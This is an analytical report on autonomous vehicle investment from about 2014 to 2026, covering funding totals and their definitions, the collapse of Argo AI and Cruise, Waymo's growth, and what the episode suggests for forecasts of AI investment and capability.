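# What the autonomous vehicle boom and bust implies for AI investment forecasts

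## The boom, the bust and the questions they raise

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a car or truck that drives itself, at least within stated limits, with no human ready to take over at the wheel. From about 2014, investors and carmakers put tens of billions of dollars into building AVs. Many of them expected to sell driverless cars, or rides in them, by around 2020, but missed that date. Funding fell after 2021, and several of the best-known developers closed or sold their AV units. But Vidal and Gupta (2026), writing for S&P Global, found that investors put more into the field in the first four months of 2026 than in any full year since at least 2017. Most of it went to Waymo, the AV company controlled by Google's parent, Alphabet.

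The episode interests people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) because AI companies now spend far more than AV companies did, based on expectations about what their software will soon be able to do. If investors misjudged driverless cars, they may be misjudging AI as well. How useful the comparison is depends on what went wrong with AVs, which is hard to settle because people have used "self-driving" to describe very different machines.

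### Levels of automation

Engineers and regulators mostly rely on SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that sorts vehicles' features into six levels by how they divide the driving between human and machine. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, even if the car can brake by itself in an emergency. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both, but in both cases the human must keep watching the road and step in when needed. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is on. A Level 3 system may require a person to take over, and that person has to be ready. A Level 4 system needs no one on standby. If something breaks, or if the vehicle nears the limits of its operating domain (the places, speeds, weather and light in which the system is designed to work),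 the system brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. Only a Level 5 system has no such limits. It could drive anywhere a typically skilled human could, though it might still pull over to wait out a blizzard.

A higher SAE level does not necessarily mean a system is harder to build. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that can handle open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International also lets the manufacturer assign the level, based on the role the designers intended for the system, regardless of how it actually performs. A company can therefore reach Level 4 by choosing a small enough operating domain, and a promise of Level 4 means little unless it specifies where, when and in what weather the system will operate.

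The first of three products to distinguish is driver assistance, which covers SAE Levels 1 and 2. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to the SAE terms, says that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. No vehicle Americans can buy goes far beyond driver assistance, since NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, tells car buyers that no vehicle on sale is fully automated.

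A robotaxi is an AV that carries paying members of the public with no driver on board. Today's robotaxis operate at Level 4 in particular cities. A company owns and cleans the fleet, rescues cars that get stuck, and provides remote assistance, meaning off-site staff who respond to a vehicle's requests or tell it how to proceed. Those staff can fall behind when many cars need help at once. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), describes a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 that put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests that remote staff were slow to answer, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

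Nobody sells a Level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere, though that is roughly what people first had in mind. Brooks recalls that "self driving car" once suggested a family car whose owner just gave it a destination, and that the phrase now means a driverless taxi service. This change affects how old forecasts are scored, because the same record can look like a late success or a plain failure depending on which kind of car the forecaster meant.

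### Who paid, and how

Venture capital firms buy shares in young private companies and hope to sell them at a profit within a limited time, when the companies list on a stock exchange or larger companies buy them. Elizabeth Todd, a lawyer who advises on such deals, told Vidal and Gupta that private equity firms want to see a way to sell their shares "within the next five to 10 years", and that some lack the patience for companies 10 to 20 years away from revenue.

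Carmakers funded autonomous vehicles from their own budgets. General Motors bought the startup Cruise in 2016, Ford invested in Argo AI a year later, and Volkswagen became Argo's other main backer. Such funding depends on a board, which can always move the money to something closer to sale. When Ford and Volkswagen gave up on Argo AI in October 2022, both turned from Level 4 to Levels 2 and 3, according to a 2023 article in The Conversation, where academics write for general readers.

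Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Alphabet has funded it ever since. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and several smaller ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Alphabet as a whole made an operating profit of $40.6 billion that quarter, so it could easily absorb the loss. An independent startup losing money at that rate would have needed new investors every few months.

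Other developers listed on the stock market, which raises a large sum at once but lets investors revalue the company every trading day. *Self-driving cars were supposed to take over the road*, a 2022 CNN article by Matt McFarland, reported that shares in three driverless-truck companies, Aurora, TuSimple and Embark, had plunged that year, as had those of several makers of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A low share price makes raising more money expensive. Borrowing came last. Waymo took out its first loan, of $5 billion, only in October 2026, and lenders expect repayment on schedule whether or not the taxis make a profit.

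Outsiders often judge the state of the field by two figures that are easy to misread. One is a company's valuation, the worth of the whole company implied by the price investors paid for a share of it. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced in February 2026 that investors had put in $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion "post-money", which means counting the new cash. The $16 billion therefore bought about 13% of the company and implied that Waymo had been worth $110 billion before the investment, although nobody had paid that amount for it. If the next buyers offer half as much per share, the valuation will fall by tens of billions of dollars even though hardly any cash has moved.

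The other figure is an impairment, an accounting charge that an owner records when it concludes that an investment is worth less than its recorded value. Suppose a carmaker pays $1 billion for a stake in an AV startup and carries it on its books at that price. If it concludes three years later that the stake is worth $300 million, it records a $700 million impairment, which reduces that quarter's reported profit even though the carmaker spent the cash three years earlier. Impairments show when owners gave up on an investment, but they are weak evidence of when the money was spent or when the project began to go wrong.

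### The chronology

The US military's research agency, DARPA, set off the modern effort with three contests. In March 2004 no vehicle finished a 142-mile desert course, and the best covered 7.5 miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and in 2007 six of eleven teams got through a mock city with traffic (DARPA, 2014). Google began its own project in 2009, and within about five years its cars had driven more than 700,000 miles on public roads, according to *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*. Uber started a programme in 2015, General Motors and Ford made their purchases in 2016 and 2017, and many companies named a year for driverless fleets. Uber sold its unit in 2020 and Lyft had done the same by 2021, while investors were still putting large sums into the field elsewhere. *2025's Mobility Investment Radar Shows Surge In Funding* (Oliver Wyman, 2025) dates the funding record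 to 2021, though for new transport technology of all kinds, not AVs alone. Argo AI closed in October 2022. Cruise stopped its service in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just struck, and General Motors disbanded the company in December 2024. By then the recovery had begun. Oliver Wyman counts $54 billion for transport technology in 2024, about $10 billion more than the year before. For AVs, Vidal and Gupta put the total for January to April 2026 at $23.26 billion, against $10.18 billion for the whole of 2025.

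### What the bust ended

Driverless service grew enormously after the closures. In the summer before Argo AI shut down, Cruise's night-time robotaxis in San Francisco completed 84 trips in June, 224 in July and 416 in August, by McFarland's count. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. By October it operated in 15 US cities, and Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, put its total distance past 300 million autonomous miles. Waymo's ride count is its own figure and measures use, not profit. Even so, it is some four thousand times Cruise's August rate of about 94 rides a week, which is hard to reconcile with the view, common in 2022, that the whole idea had failed.

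Other companies also acquired some of what the failed or abandoned projects had built. Aurora took over Uber's self-driving unit, and Toyota bought Lyft's. Aurora's founder Chris Urmson, who had earlier led Google's project, turned to trucks that stay mostly on highways, which are easier than city streets. Most of the survivors narrowed the problem in this way. Level 4 driving continued in selected places with people on call, but investors who bet on a private car that can drive itself anywhere are still waiting for one.

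### Two kinds of forecast

An investment forecast predicts how much money will flow into a technology. In March 2026, for example, Uber said it would invest up to $1.25 billion in the carmaker Rivian through 2031 and planned to deploy up to 50,000 robotaxis. A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do, and when. The best-known example in this field comes from Elon Musk of Tesla, who by McFarland's account said every year from 2017 to 2022 that software capable of full self-driving would probably arrive the next year.

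Investment and capability don't always advance together. Investors may spend every dollar a forecaster expected and get no working product, and engineers may reach a milestone years after the investors have left. But forecasts of one depend on forecasts of the other. Uber's plan makes sense only if Rivian's vehicles can work as robotaxis within a few years, so the dollar figure depends on a capability forecast. Brooks, who has published dated predictions about self-driving since January 2018, thinks many forecasters go wrong in linking the two because they assume that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at the same speed.

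### Three claims to test

The most common reading of the AV story is that investment outpaced the technology. A 2023 article in The Conversation said that proponents had "woefully underestimated the technological challenges". The long delay between demonstration and service fits that reading. DARPA describes its 2007 contest as proof that urban driving without a human "could become a reality", yet San Francisco's robotaxi services did not win their first approval until June 2022. McFarland gives the usual explanation, which is that each odd situation on the road is rare, but there are so many kinds that a fleet constantly meets one. The article in The Conversation also mentions the rising cost of capital as another cause. If more expensive capital would have made these companies run out of money however well their cars drove, the bust is weak evidence about the technology. Deciding between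 the two explanations requires comparing funding and performance year by year.

A bolder claim is that investors and forecasters may be misjudging AI spending and timelines in the same way. This treats self-driving as part of the reference class for AI, meaning the set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will turn out. The sums are larger for AI. Venture funding of all kinds reached a record $510 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026, which Riley (2026), in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*, links to the AI boom. Alphabet alone spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, most of it on AI infrastructure, which is more than double what the entire AV field raised from January to April. Brooks already applies the pattern to humanoid robots, and expects most early companies to shut quietly and the rest to redefine their product as something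 achievable. AI models may not belong in the same class, because their makers can sell them while they are still unreliable, whereas a robotaxi company has little to sell until the car can do without a driver. Hong's figures for Alphabet fit this distinction. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power for AI and other uses, more than doubled its revenue in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, about eighty times the revenue of the division containing Waymo.

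Forecasters also made mistakes in the other direction. A 2023 article in The Conversation predicted that the cost of capital would make it harder for AV startups to raise money. By April 2026, AV funding for the year had already passed every previous annual total, although about two-thirds of it went to one company that was no longer really a startup. A forecaster whose only lesson from AVs was to expect delays would have been wrong about funding in 2026.

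The remaining claim is that safety spending, meaning the money, staff and computing power devoted to preventing harm from a system, suffers when money is tight or competition is intense. These pressures tend to arrive at opposite ends of the cycle. A company short of cash may cut work that brings in no revenue, while a company with plenty of cash and a rival close behind may rush its own safety checks. The best-known AV accidents involved companies in the second position. An Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when the rush was near its height. Cruise's accident came in 2023, the year its chief executive had said would open a "rapid scaling phase", and Brooks writes that the company was not entirely forthcoming about it. The timing suggests that competition may have contributed to both accidents, but investigators' findings are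 needed to show whether either company spent less on safety than it otherwise would have.

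## What the funding totals count

Published estimates of the money that went into AVs range from $16 billion to more than $200 billion. Their different dates explain only part of the gap. Some include takeovers of chipmakers, ride-hailing companies or makers of military drones, and most leave out carmakers' spending on their own engineers. Whether the AV boom looks small or large beside today's AI spending depends largely on these choices.

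### The Brookings count

The Washington think tank Brookings made the first attempt at a grand total in *Gauging investment in self-driving cars*, published in October 2017. Companies don't have to report what they spend on self-driving research, so Brookings searched press articles, company filings and the startup database Crunchbase for deals announced between August 2014 and June 2017. It found more than 160 investments, partnerships and acquisitions, whose announced values "approach $80 billion", though the heading above that sentence puts the total at "more than $80 billion".

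In *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years*, Ausick described a spreadsheet of 56 investments that Brookings released and put the total at about $76 billion. Two deals made up about four-fifths of that. Qualcomm's purchase of NXP, a Dutch firm that supplies chips to carmakers, accounted for $47 billion, and Intel's purchase of Mobileye, which makes cameras and chips for driver assistance, accounted for $15.3 billion.

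Qualcomm never bought NXP, although Ausick wrote that it had paid for the company. Qualcomm (2018) announced in July 2018 that it was ending the acquisition and would pay NXP a $2 billion termination fee. The bid collapsed more because of the trade dispute between the United States and China than because of anything to do with cars. eWeek's *Qualcomm to Spike NXP Deal in Wake of U.S.-China Trade War* gave the offer as $38 billion in 2016 and $44 billion by 2018, so the $47 billion on the Brookings list probably includes NXP debt that Qualcomm would have taken on.

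When Intel bought Mobileye, its money went to Mobileye's shareholders. A takeover price reflects what the buyer thinks a business is worth, but it is a poor guide to how much anyone then spends on engineers and test cars.

Without those two deals, Brookings' $80 billion falls to about $18 billion, and Ausick's total falls to about $14 billion. Some of the remaining investments are only loosely connected with driverless cars. German carmakers paid $3 billion for the digital mapping company HERE, and Intel later put $390 million into it. Apple invested $1 billion in the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, and General Motors put $500 million into Lyft. Subtracting these from the $14 billion leaves roughly $9 billion, including the $1 billion that General Motors paid for Cruise and the $1 billion that Ford put into Argo AI.

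Brookings tried to measure an "ecosystem" of chips, sensors, maps and fleets, and warned that the true total was probably much higher because so much spending was private. Journalists dropped the distinction between deals and research. In March 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, McIntyre (2018) wrote in *Will $80 Billion Investment in Self-Driving Cars Be a Waste?* that scores of companies had spent over $80 billion "in research". More than half of that sum was a still-pending bid for a chipmaker.

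### Where the larger figures came from

In October 2022, the month Argo AI closed, Claims Journal reprinted a Bloomberg column titled *Driverless Car Development Sets Ablaze a Bonfire of Billions*. The columnist wrote that AV companies and their suppliers had spent about $75 billion developing the technology, but gave no source. The figure is close to Ausick's $76 billion, though that may be a coincidence.

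The $100 billion that other journalists quoted probably comes from the consultancy McKinsey's figures. *Mobility's future*, which covers 2010 to 2020, gives $206 billion for AV technologies and "smart mobility" together. Ride-hailing took $83 billion, which McKinsey says was over 80% of smart mobility, so smart mobility received between $83 billion and $104 billion. That leaves $102 billion to $123 billion for AV technologies. But McKinsey puts semiconductors ($51 billion) and parts for driver assistance ($36 billion) under automation. If the AV total includes all of that money, only $15 billion to $36 billion went to everything else in the category, including the companies writing the driving software.

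The Daily Upside, a business newsletter, cited McKinsey for "some $200 billion" in self-driving funding by 2021. This is apparently the $206 billion total that includes a decade of funding for ride-hailing companies.

McKinsey's totals depend heavily on its definitions. Autovista24's *Risk-averse auto players account for only 5% of the investment* reported a McKinsey count of about $40 billion since 2010 for AVs, electrification, connectivity and shared transport combined, excluding Mobileye and the five largest ride-hailing firms. *Mobility's future* gives nearly $330 billion for the same four fields. For AVs alone, McKinsey (2022) counted $161 billion across 464 companies, and McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* counted $231 billion across 612 companies by July 2025. Each total is valid on its own terms, so a writer can find a reputable source for either a large or a small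 AV total.

### Year by year

Cumulative totals never fall, so they can't show a bust. Several firms publish yearly figures, but they define the field differently. Crunchbase follows funding rounds in startups. PitchBook covers venture capital in all transport technology, and its *Mobility Tech VC Trends* (Geurkink, 2025) separates out autonomous driving. The consultancy Oliver Wyman counts "connected and self-driving" hardware and software. The S&P data that Vidal and Gupta used cover private equity deals in AV makers and in suppliers of their components, software and services.

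AV funding by year, in billions of dollars (Crunchbase's figures are as the press reported them):

| Year | Crunchbase | Geurkink | Oliver Wyman | Vidal and Gupta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12.7 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 5.9 | – | 9.2 | – |
| 2023 | 5.7 to 5.9 | about 2.8 | 7.0, later about 9.1 | – |
| 2024 | 12.1 | 10.8 | 18.2 | – |
| 2025 | 5.9 | – | – | 10.2 |
| 2026 | 21.4 (to 15 April) | – | – | 23.3 (to 28 April) |

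The fall in AV funding in 2022 is well established. Crunchbase's total dropped by more than half, and *The self-driving car investment crash, in one handy chart* cites the investment firm F-Prime Capital for a drop of nearly 60%. F-Prime's figures for robotics as a whole fell by only a third, from $18 billion to $12 billion, so AV companies lost a larger share of their funding than robot makers in general.

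Estimates of AV funding in 2023 range from $2.8 billion to about $9 billion, partly because firms revise their earlier figures. Reports of Crunchbase's 2023 total differ slightly, as one would expect when a database adds deals that companies disclosed late or moves a company to another category. Oliver Wyman's revision was much larger. It initially put AV funding at $7 billion in 2023, down from $9.2 billion in 2022. A year later, it reported that the $18.2 billion raised in 2024 was double the previous year's total, which implies about $9.1 billion for 2023. Unless the 2022 figure also rose, the revision nearly eliminates the decline that Oliver Wyman first reported for 2023.

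The date of the peak is also uncertain. McKinsey's 2022 data show AV investment at its highest in 2016 and 2017. McKinsey's *Where does shared autonomous mobility go next?* dates the peak for shared AVs to 2017 in China, at $10 billion, and to 2019 in the United States, at $25 billion. It estimates that investment had fallen to $2 billion in China and $3 billion in the United States by 2022. The 2019 American figure exceeds the $23.26 billion that Vidal and Gupta reported as a worldwide record in 2026. McKinsey's number probably includes money for ride-hailing companies, and 2026 is a record only if that money is excluded.

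### Waymo and everyone else

Crunchbase's $21.4 billion for early 2026 consists of $16 billion for Waymo, $2 billion for Shield AI and about $3.4 billion for all other companies. Shield AI is a defence firm that builds drones and software for flying military aircraft. S&P's tally evidently excludes Shield AI's round, since Vidal and Gupta name a smaller one, Saronic's $1.75 billion, as the largest after Waymo's. Saronic makes uncrewed boats. Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) includes Shield AI and Saronic among the defence startups that raised $14.6 billion in the first five months of the year. Adding an AV total to a defence total would therefore count some of the same money twice.

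Without Waymo and Saronic, S&P's total falls from $23.26 billion to about $5.5 billion across 52 deals, which is still about two-thirds above the pace of 2025. Investors made deals at about the same rate in both years, with 54 in the first four months of 2026 and 172 in all of 2025, but the average deal was larger in 2026.

Waymo also accounts for most of the rebound in 2024. It raised $5.6 billion that October, about half of the AV funding that Geurkink counted for the year. Without that round, Crunchbase's 2024 total would be about $6.5 billion, close to its figures for 2022, 2023 and 2025. By Crunchbase's count, then, funding for the rest of the industry barely changed over those four years, while headlines described a crash, a recovery and another fall. In Geurkink's figures, funding outside Waymo rose from about $2.8 billion in 2023 to $5.2 billion in 2024, though the number of deals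 fell by more than a fifth.

Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Waymo's parent, would contribute $13 billion of the round. Waymo confirmed that Alphabet took part but gave no amount. If the report is right, outside investors supplied about $3 billion, and S&P's four-month total falls to about $10.3 billion without Alphabet's share. That is still a strong four months, roughly equal to investment in the field in all of 2025. But the $23 billion total would overstate how widespread confidence in AVs is, because much of it would be a parent company continuing to fund its subsidiary.

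### What the deal data leave out

Deal totals include Alphabet's money only when Waymo sells shares. For years Alphabet paid for the project from its own budget, so the totals omit that spending. Ausick cited an estimate of $1.1 billion for 2009 to 2015, which was probably low because Alphabet reported the programme's costs together with those of other ventures. If Alphabet had supplied its reported $13 billion in 2026 from its budget too, S&P's total would have been less than half as large, even though Waymo would have had the same amount to spend.

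The funding totals also leave out carmakers' internal budgets. McKinsey estimated that established car companies had set aside more than $200 billion since 2014 to develop new technologies in-house, with about 80% going to electrification. The remaining $40 billion or so covered AVs, connectivity and shared transport. The same companies had put only $20 billion to $25 billion into outside firms in all these fields since 2010. Bloomberg's *Carmakers Play Numbers Game in $53 Billion Self-Driving Splurge* (2022) gave a higher figure for self-driving alone.

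Rankings of individual spenders have the same problem as the totals. The Next Web's *Guess who’s the biggest investor in self-driving tech?* put Samsung first because it paid $8 billion for Harman, a maker of car audio and infotainment systems, so Samsung's rank mostly reflects the price of an audio business. Toyota came second with $5 billion, more than half of which went to setting up its own research company, and General Motors came third with $4.9 billion for Cruise.

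The most direct estimate of engineering costs comes from the news site The Information. *Apple and Its Rivals Have Spent $16 Billion on Self-Driving Cars* reports the site's finding that 30 companies had spent at least $16 billion developing fully self-driving cars, with little or no revenue to show for it. Adding this figure to a deal total would count some money twice, such as $1 billion that a startup raises and then spends on engineers. The figure is also a minimum and excludes spending by other companies.

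Brookings searched only English-language sources, so it also missed Chinese deals that drew no attention abroad. Later databases cover China better. Vidal and Gupta counted 54 deals in early 2026, of which 18 were in China, more than in any other country, although the largest Chinese deal was $500 million and American companies raised $18.27 billion of the total. For 2024, Oliver Wyman counted $6.6 billion in Asia, $10 billion in the Americas and $1.5 billion in Europe. Some of the apparent growth in funding since 2017 may therefore come from better coverage.

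Chinese AV companies have also raised money on stock markets, and venture capital totals exclude that money. In late 2024 the chip and software company Horizon Robotics raised $696 million by listing in Hong Kong, and the robotaxi developer Pony.ai raised $260 million by listing in New York. Geurkink counts both listings as exits, which let early investors sell their shares, rather than as funding for the sector.

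### The Brookings forecast

Brookings ended its study by predicting that the figure for 2018 would be "substantially more" than the $80 billion it had counted up to 2017. Taken literally, this meant more money in one year than in the previous three. Investment fell far short of that. S&P counted less than $23.26 billion in every full year from 2017 to 2025. Geurkink puts 2018 venture funding for all transport technology, including electric vehicles, ride-hailing and delivery, at $58.7 billion. Brookings also counted corporate takeovers, so the comparison isn't exact, but McKinsey found that AV investment peaked in 2017 and then "dropped significantly".

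Brookings may have meant that the running total would be well above $80 billion by the end of 2018. Even that forecast did badly, because the failure of the NXP bid took $47 billion off the total in July. The industry would have needed $47 billion of new deals to get back to Brookings' starting total.

Qualcomm's bid for NXP probably also misled Brookings about the trend. Brookings saw an "inflection point" in 2016 and agreed with a CNN story that had called the year a tipping point. Qualcomm announced the bid that October, and it was worth more than all the other deals on the list combined. Brookings admitted that it was too early to know where the curve was heading and that an early burst of investment might level out, but it still concluded that the upward trend would continue.

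A less specific Brookings prediction proved more accurate. If AVs were the leading edge of AI, Brookings wrote, the $80 billion was "a precursor of things to come" in fields such as language processing and image recognition. Investors have since put far more into AI, and Riley credits AI investment for 2026's record venture funding. But Brookings had also quoted Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, who expected the car to be the first major commercial success among autonomous systems, and language software reached a mass market before self-driving cars did.

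## Valuations, mergers and shutdowns at individual companies

Yearly totals don't show how few people decided the fate of most AV companies. Argo AI and Cruise together employed about 6,000 people at their largest, and each ended when one carmaker's management decided to stop funding it, though both carmakers could have afforded to continue. Other developers sold themselves to a richer company, as Zoox did to Amazon. Others had gone public, and shareholders sold so heavily in 2022 that raising more money became very expensive.

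The table lists the main cases, with valuations that are only roughly comparable. Most are based on what private investors paid for a small stake, while those for Aurora, TuSimple and Embark are what each company was worth when it went public in 2021.

| Company | Main backers | Money put in | Highest valuation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argo AI | Ford, Volkswagen | About $3 billion from Ford; $1 billion in cash and a $1.6 billion unit from Volkswagen | $12.4 billion (2021) | Closed in October 2022 |
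| Cruise | General Motors | More than $10 billion | About $30 billion (early 2021) | General Motors ended robotaxi funding in December 2024 |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Uber, Toyota, SoftBank | $1 billion from outside investors | $7.25 billion (2019) | Went to Aurora in a deal of December 2020 |
| Zoox | Venture capital firms | About $1 billion | $3.2 billion (2018) | Amazon bought it in 2020 |
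| Aurora | Public shareholders | – | $13 billion (2021) | Lost at least 80% of its share price in 2022, but survived |
| TuSimple | Public shareholders | More than $1 billion at listing | $8.5 billion (2021) | Left the Nasdaq exchange in 2024 |
| Embark | Public shareholders | – | About $5 billion (2021) | Sold for $71 million in 2023 |
| Mobileye | Intel | $15.3 billion purchase price | More than $50 billion (Intel's reported hope) | Intel listed it in October 2022, aiming for about $16 billion |
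| Waymo | Alphabet | $21.6 billion from all investors since October 2024, plus a $5 billion loan | $126 billion (February 2026) | Runs robotaxis in 15 US cities |
| Wayve | Microsoft, Nvidia, Uber | – | $8.5 billion (July 2026) | Still independent |

### Argo AI

Bryan Salesky, who had helped start Google's self-driving project, and Peter Rander, who came from Uber's, founded Argo AI in late 2016. Ford pledged $1 billion a few months later. NBC DFW reports that Ford hoped to catch up with Google, Uber and Tesla. According to Welch and Trudell (2022), in *Tesla, Ford and VW Sound the Death Knell for Driverless Car Hype*, Ford expected that by 2021 it would be widely selling cars that could drive themselves in certain conditions.

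Volkswagen agreed to join Ford in backing Argo AI in 2019, at a valuation of more than $7 billion. Press accounts usually put its contribution at $2.6 billion, but *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022) splits that into $1 billion of cash and Volkswagen's own self-driving unit, which the partners valued at $1.6 billion. More than 60% of the investment was therefore people and software, and Argo still had to pay those people. By 2021 Argo's valuation had reached $12.4 billion. It had 2,000 staff, was testing cars in seven cities and was considering a stock market listing.

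About 18 months later, on 26 October 2022, Ford announced that it was giving up on Argo. John Lawler, the chief financial officer, said a return on full self-driving was more than five years away, and Jim Farley, the chief executive, said it would take billions of dollars more. "Profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off," Farley said, and he doubted that Ford would need to develop the technology itself. Argo had looked for other investors and found none. People familiar with the matter told Naughton and Raymunt that Ford's decision led Volkswagen to leave too. The chief executives who had made the alliance, Jim Hackett at Ford and Herbert Diess at Volkswagen, had lost or left their jobs by then, so neither company's leader had a personal stake in defending it.

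Ford stopped funding Argo even though it ended the third quarter of 2022 with nearly $50 billion in cash and available credit, according to MarketBeat's *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. It said self-driving would take longer and cost more than expected, and did not cite any particular failure of Argo's cars. It moved the money it had meant for Argo to driver assistance and Level 3 features. In the month Ford announced its decision, Volkswagen announced a €2.4 billion deal with Horizon Robotics, about as much as it had put into Argo.

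Argo's closure produced a $2.7 billion impairment, which pushed Ford to a net loss of $827 million for the quarter. The impairment is a poor measure of the cash Ford lost, although newspapers treated it as the cost of the failure. In 2020, when Volkswagen's investment raised the value of Ford's stake, Ford had recorded a gain of $3.5 billion, most of which it never received in cash. The impairment two years later largely cancelled that gain. Ford spent a similar amount on Argo, about $3 billion by MarketBeat's summary, but over more than five years.

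### Cruise

Ford and General Motors, the two largest American carmakers, were looking at much the same technology and market, but in the same week that Ford withdrew, General Motors decided to put more money into Cruise (Lienert and White 2022). Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told analysts that companies with the best product had "pulled ahead and are accelerating". Cruise had lost $1.4 billion in the first nine months of 2022 and was aiming for $1 billion of revenue in 2025. Harrison (2024) recalls in *GM Pulls the Plug on Cruise* that Mary Barra, General Motors' chief executive, said in 2023 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

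General Motors paid $1 billion in 2016 for Cruise, then a team of fewer than 50 people. New investors valued Cruise at about $30 billion in early 2021. In March 2022 General Motors bought out one of them, SoftBank's Vision Fund, for $2.1 billion, according to its 2024 annual report (*Form 10-K*). A Claims Journal column calculated that this price valued the whole company at about $19 billion, more than a third below the 2021 valuation. This was 19 months before the accident that people usually blame for Cruise's end. General Motors also invested another $1.35 billion in Cruise in SoftBank's place. The $2.1 billion counts towards what Cruise cost General Motors, but it went to an investor who wanted to leave and paid for no engineering.

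The same filing gives Cruise's accounts for its last three years, in billions of dollars:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Operating loss before one-off charges | 1.89 | 2.70 | 1.70 |
| Restructuring charges | – | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Cash used in operations | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Cash invested by General Motors | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Very little of Cruise's revenue can have come from taxi fares. General Motors reclassified most of it as interest and other non-operating income in its group accounts, and it was highest in 2024, when Cruise's driverless taxis were off the road. Some published losses are larger than those in the filing. Harrison gives $3.5 billion for 2023. Adding that year's restructuring charge to the operating loss in the filing gives about $3.2 billion, which accounts for most of the difference.

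Cruise stopped all its cars in October 2023, after an accident in San Francisco. *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) reports that General Motors' executives said for more than a year that the robotaxis would soon return and that they were still committed to Cruise. In June 2024 General Motors backed this up by lending Cruise $0.9 billion through a note that it could convert into shares. But it also shelved the Origin, Cruise's purpose-built robotaxi, at a cost of $0.6 billion. On 10 December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding robotaxi work and move Cruise's engineers to driver assistance for its own cars.

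On the conference call, Barra blamed growing competition and the "considerable time and expense" of expanding a robotaxi service (Fortune, 2024). Mathews points out that Cruise had only one major competitor, Waymo. Paul Jacobson, the chief financial officer, told analysts that General Motors had talked to potential investors over the previous year, but that none of the options suited its shareholders. S&P Global quotes him as saying that a robotaxi business would need much more time and capital "beyond the $10 billion we have already invested".

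Cruise could not have carried on without its parent. It had $0.3 billion of cash at the end of 2024 and had used $2.2 billion in its operations that year, so its cash would have lasted about seven weeks at that rate. General Motors reported a net profit of $6.0 billion for 2024 in *GM releases full-year and fourth-quarter 2024 results and 2025 guidance* (2025). In November 2023, the month after Cruise grounded its cars, General Motors' board had approved a $10 billion purchase of the company's own shares, and the company spent another $7.1 billion on its shares in 2024. The total was about $17 billion in 14 months, well above the roughly $10 billion that Cruise had received in eight years. According to its annual report, General Motors wants an average return of at least 20% a year on the capital it invests in the business, and returns to shareholders the cash it doesn't need. A robotaxi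 service with no profit in sight could not compete with those uses of cash, and General Motors promised savings of more than $1 billion a year in *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024).

The accident probably still mattered a good deal. The fines came to only about $2.1 million, but Cruise lost a year of service and most of its senior managers. During that year Waymo added cities, and the competition that Barra complained about grew. But Cruise's valuation had been falling since early 2022, and its losses were already rising before the accident. Even without the accident, Cruise would have needed billions more from the same board.

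Outside shareholders who still held Cruise shares at the end got almost nothing for them. General Motors' stake in Cruise rose from about 90% to about 97% in December 2024, and the company reported paying "an insignificant amount" for the preferred shares it bought from outsiders that month. In all of 2024, it spent about $0.1 billion buying Cruise shares from other holders. If that bought 7% of Cruise, the whole company was worth about $1.4 billion, or a twentieth of its value in early 2021. The estimate is rough because General Motors rounds its figures and different classes of share carry different rights.

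General Motors took $0.5 billion in charges for closing Cruise's robotaxi business, less than a fifth of Ford's impairment on Argo, though General Motors had spent at least three times as much. The difference is mostly due to accounting. General Motors owned most of Cruise, so it included Cruise's losses in the group's results every year. Ford owned only part of Argo, carried the stake on its books as an investment and wrote it off all at once in October 2022. Dating the bust by its largest impairments therefore puts too much weight on that month and misses the years in which General Motors was losing more.

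### Developers that found a buyer

Uber gave up its self-driving unit in December 2020, two years after its test car killed a pedestrian and while the company was trying to become profitable. Uber received no cash in the deal, which most accounts call a sale to Aurora. It invested $400 million in Aurora and handed over the unit in return for a large block of Aurora's shares. Twenty months earlier, Toyota, SoftBank and the parts maker Denso had paid $1 billion for a small stake in the unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. Aurora's shares fell in 2022, which reduced the value of Uber's stake.

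Zoox, a San Francisco startup that was designing its own robotaxi from scratch, sold itself to Amazon a few months before the Uber deal. Amazon did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at a little over $1.2 billion, compared with a valuation of $3.2 billion in 2018. Zoox's later investors lost money, but its engineers kept working, and four years later Mathews counted it among the few American companies still pursuing robotaxis. The sale replaced investors who had to be persuaded every year or two with a single owner that could fund Zoox for a long time or stop. Cruise was in a similar position before 2024, but Amazon has kept funding Zoox.

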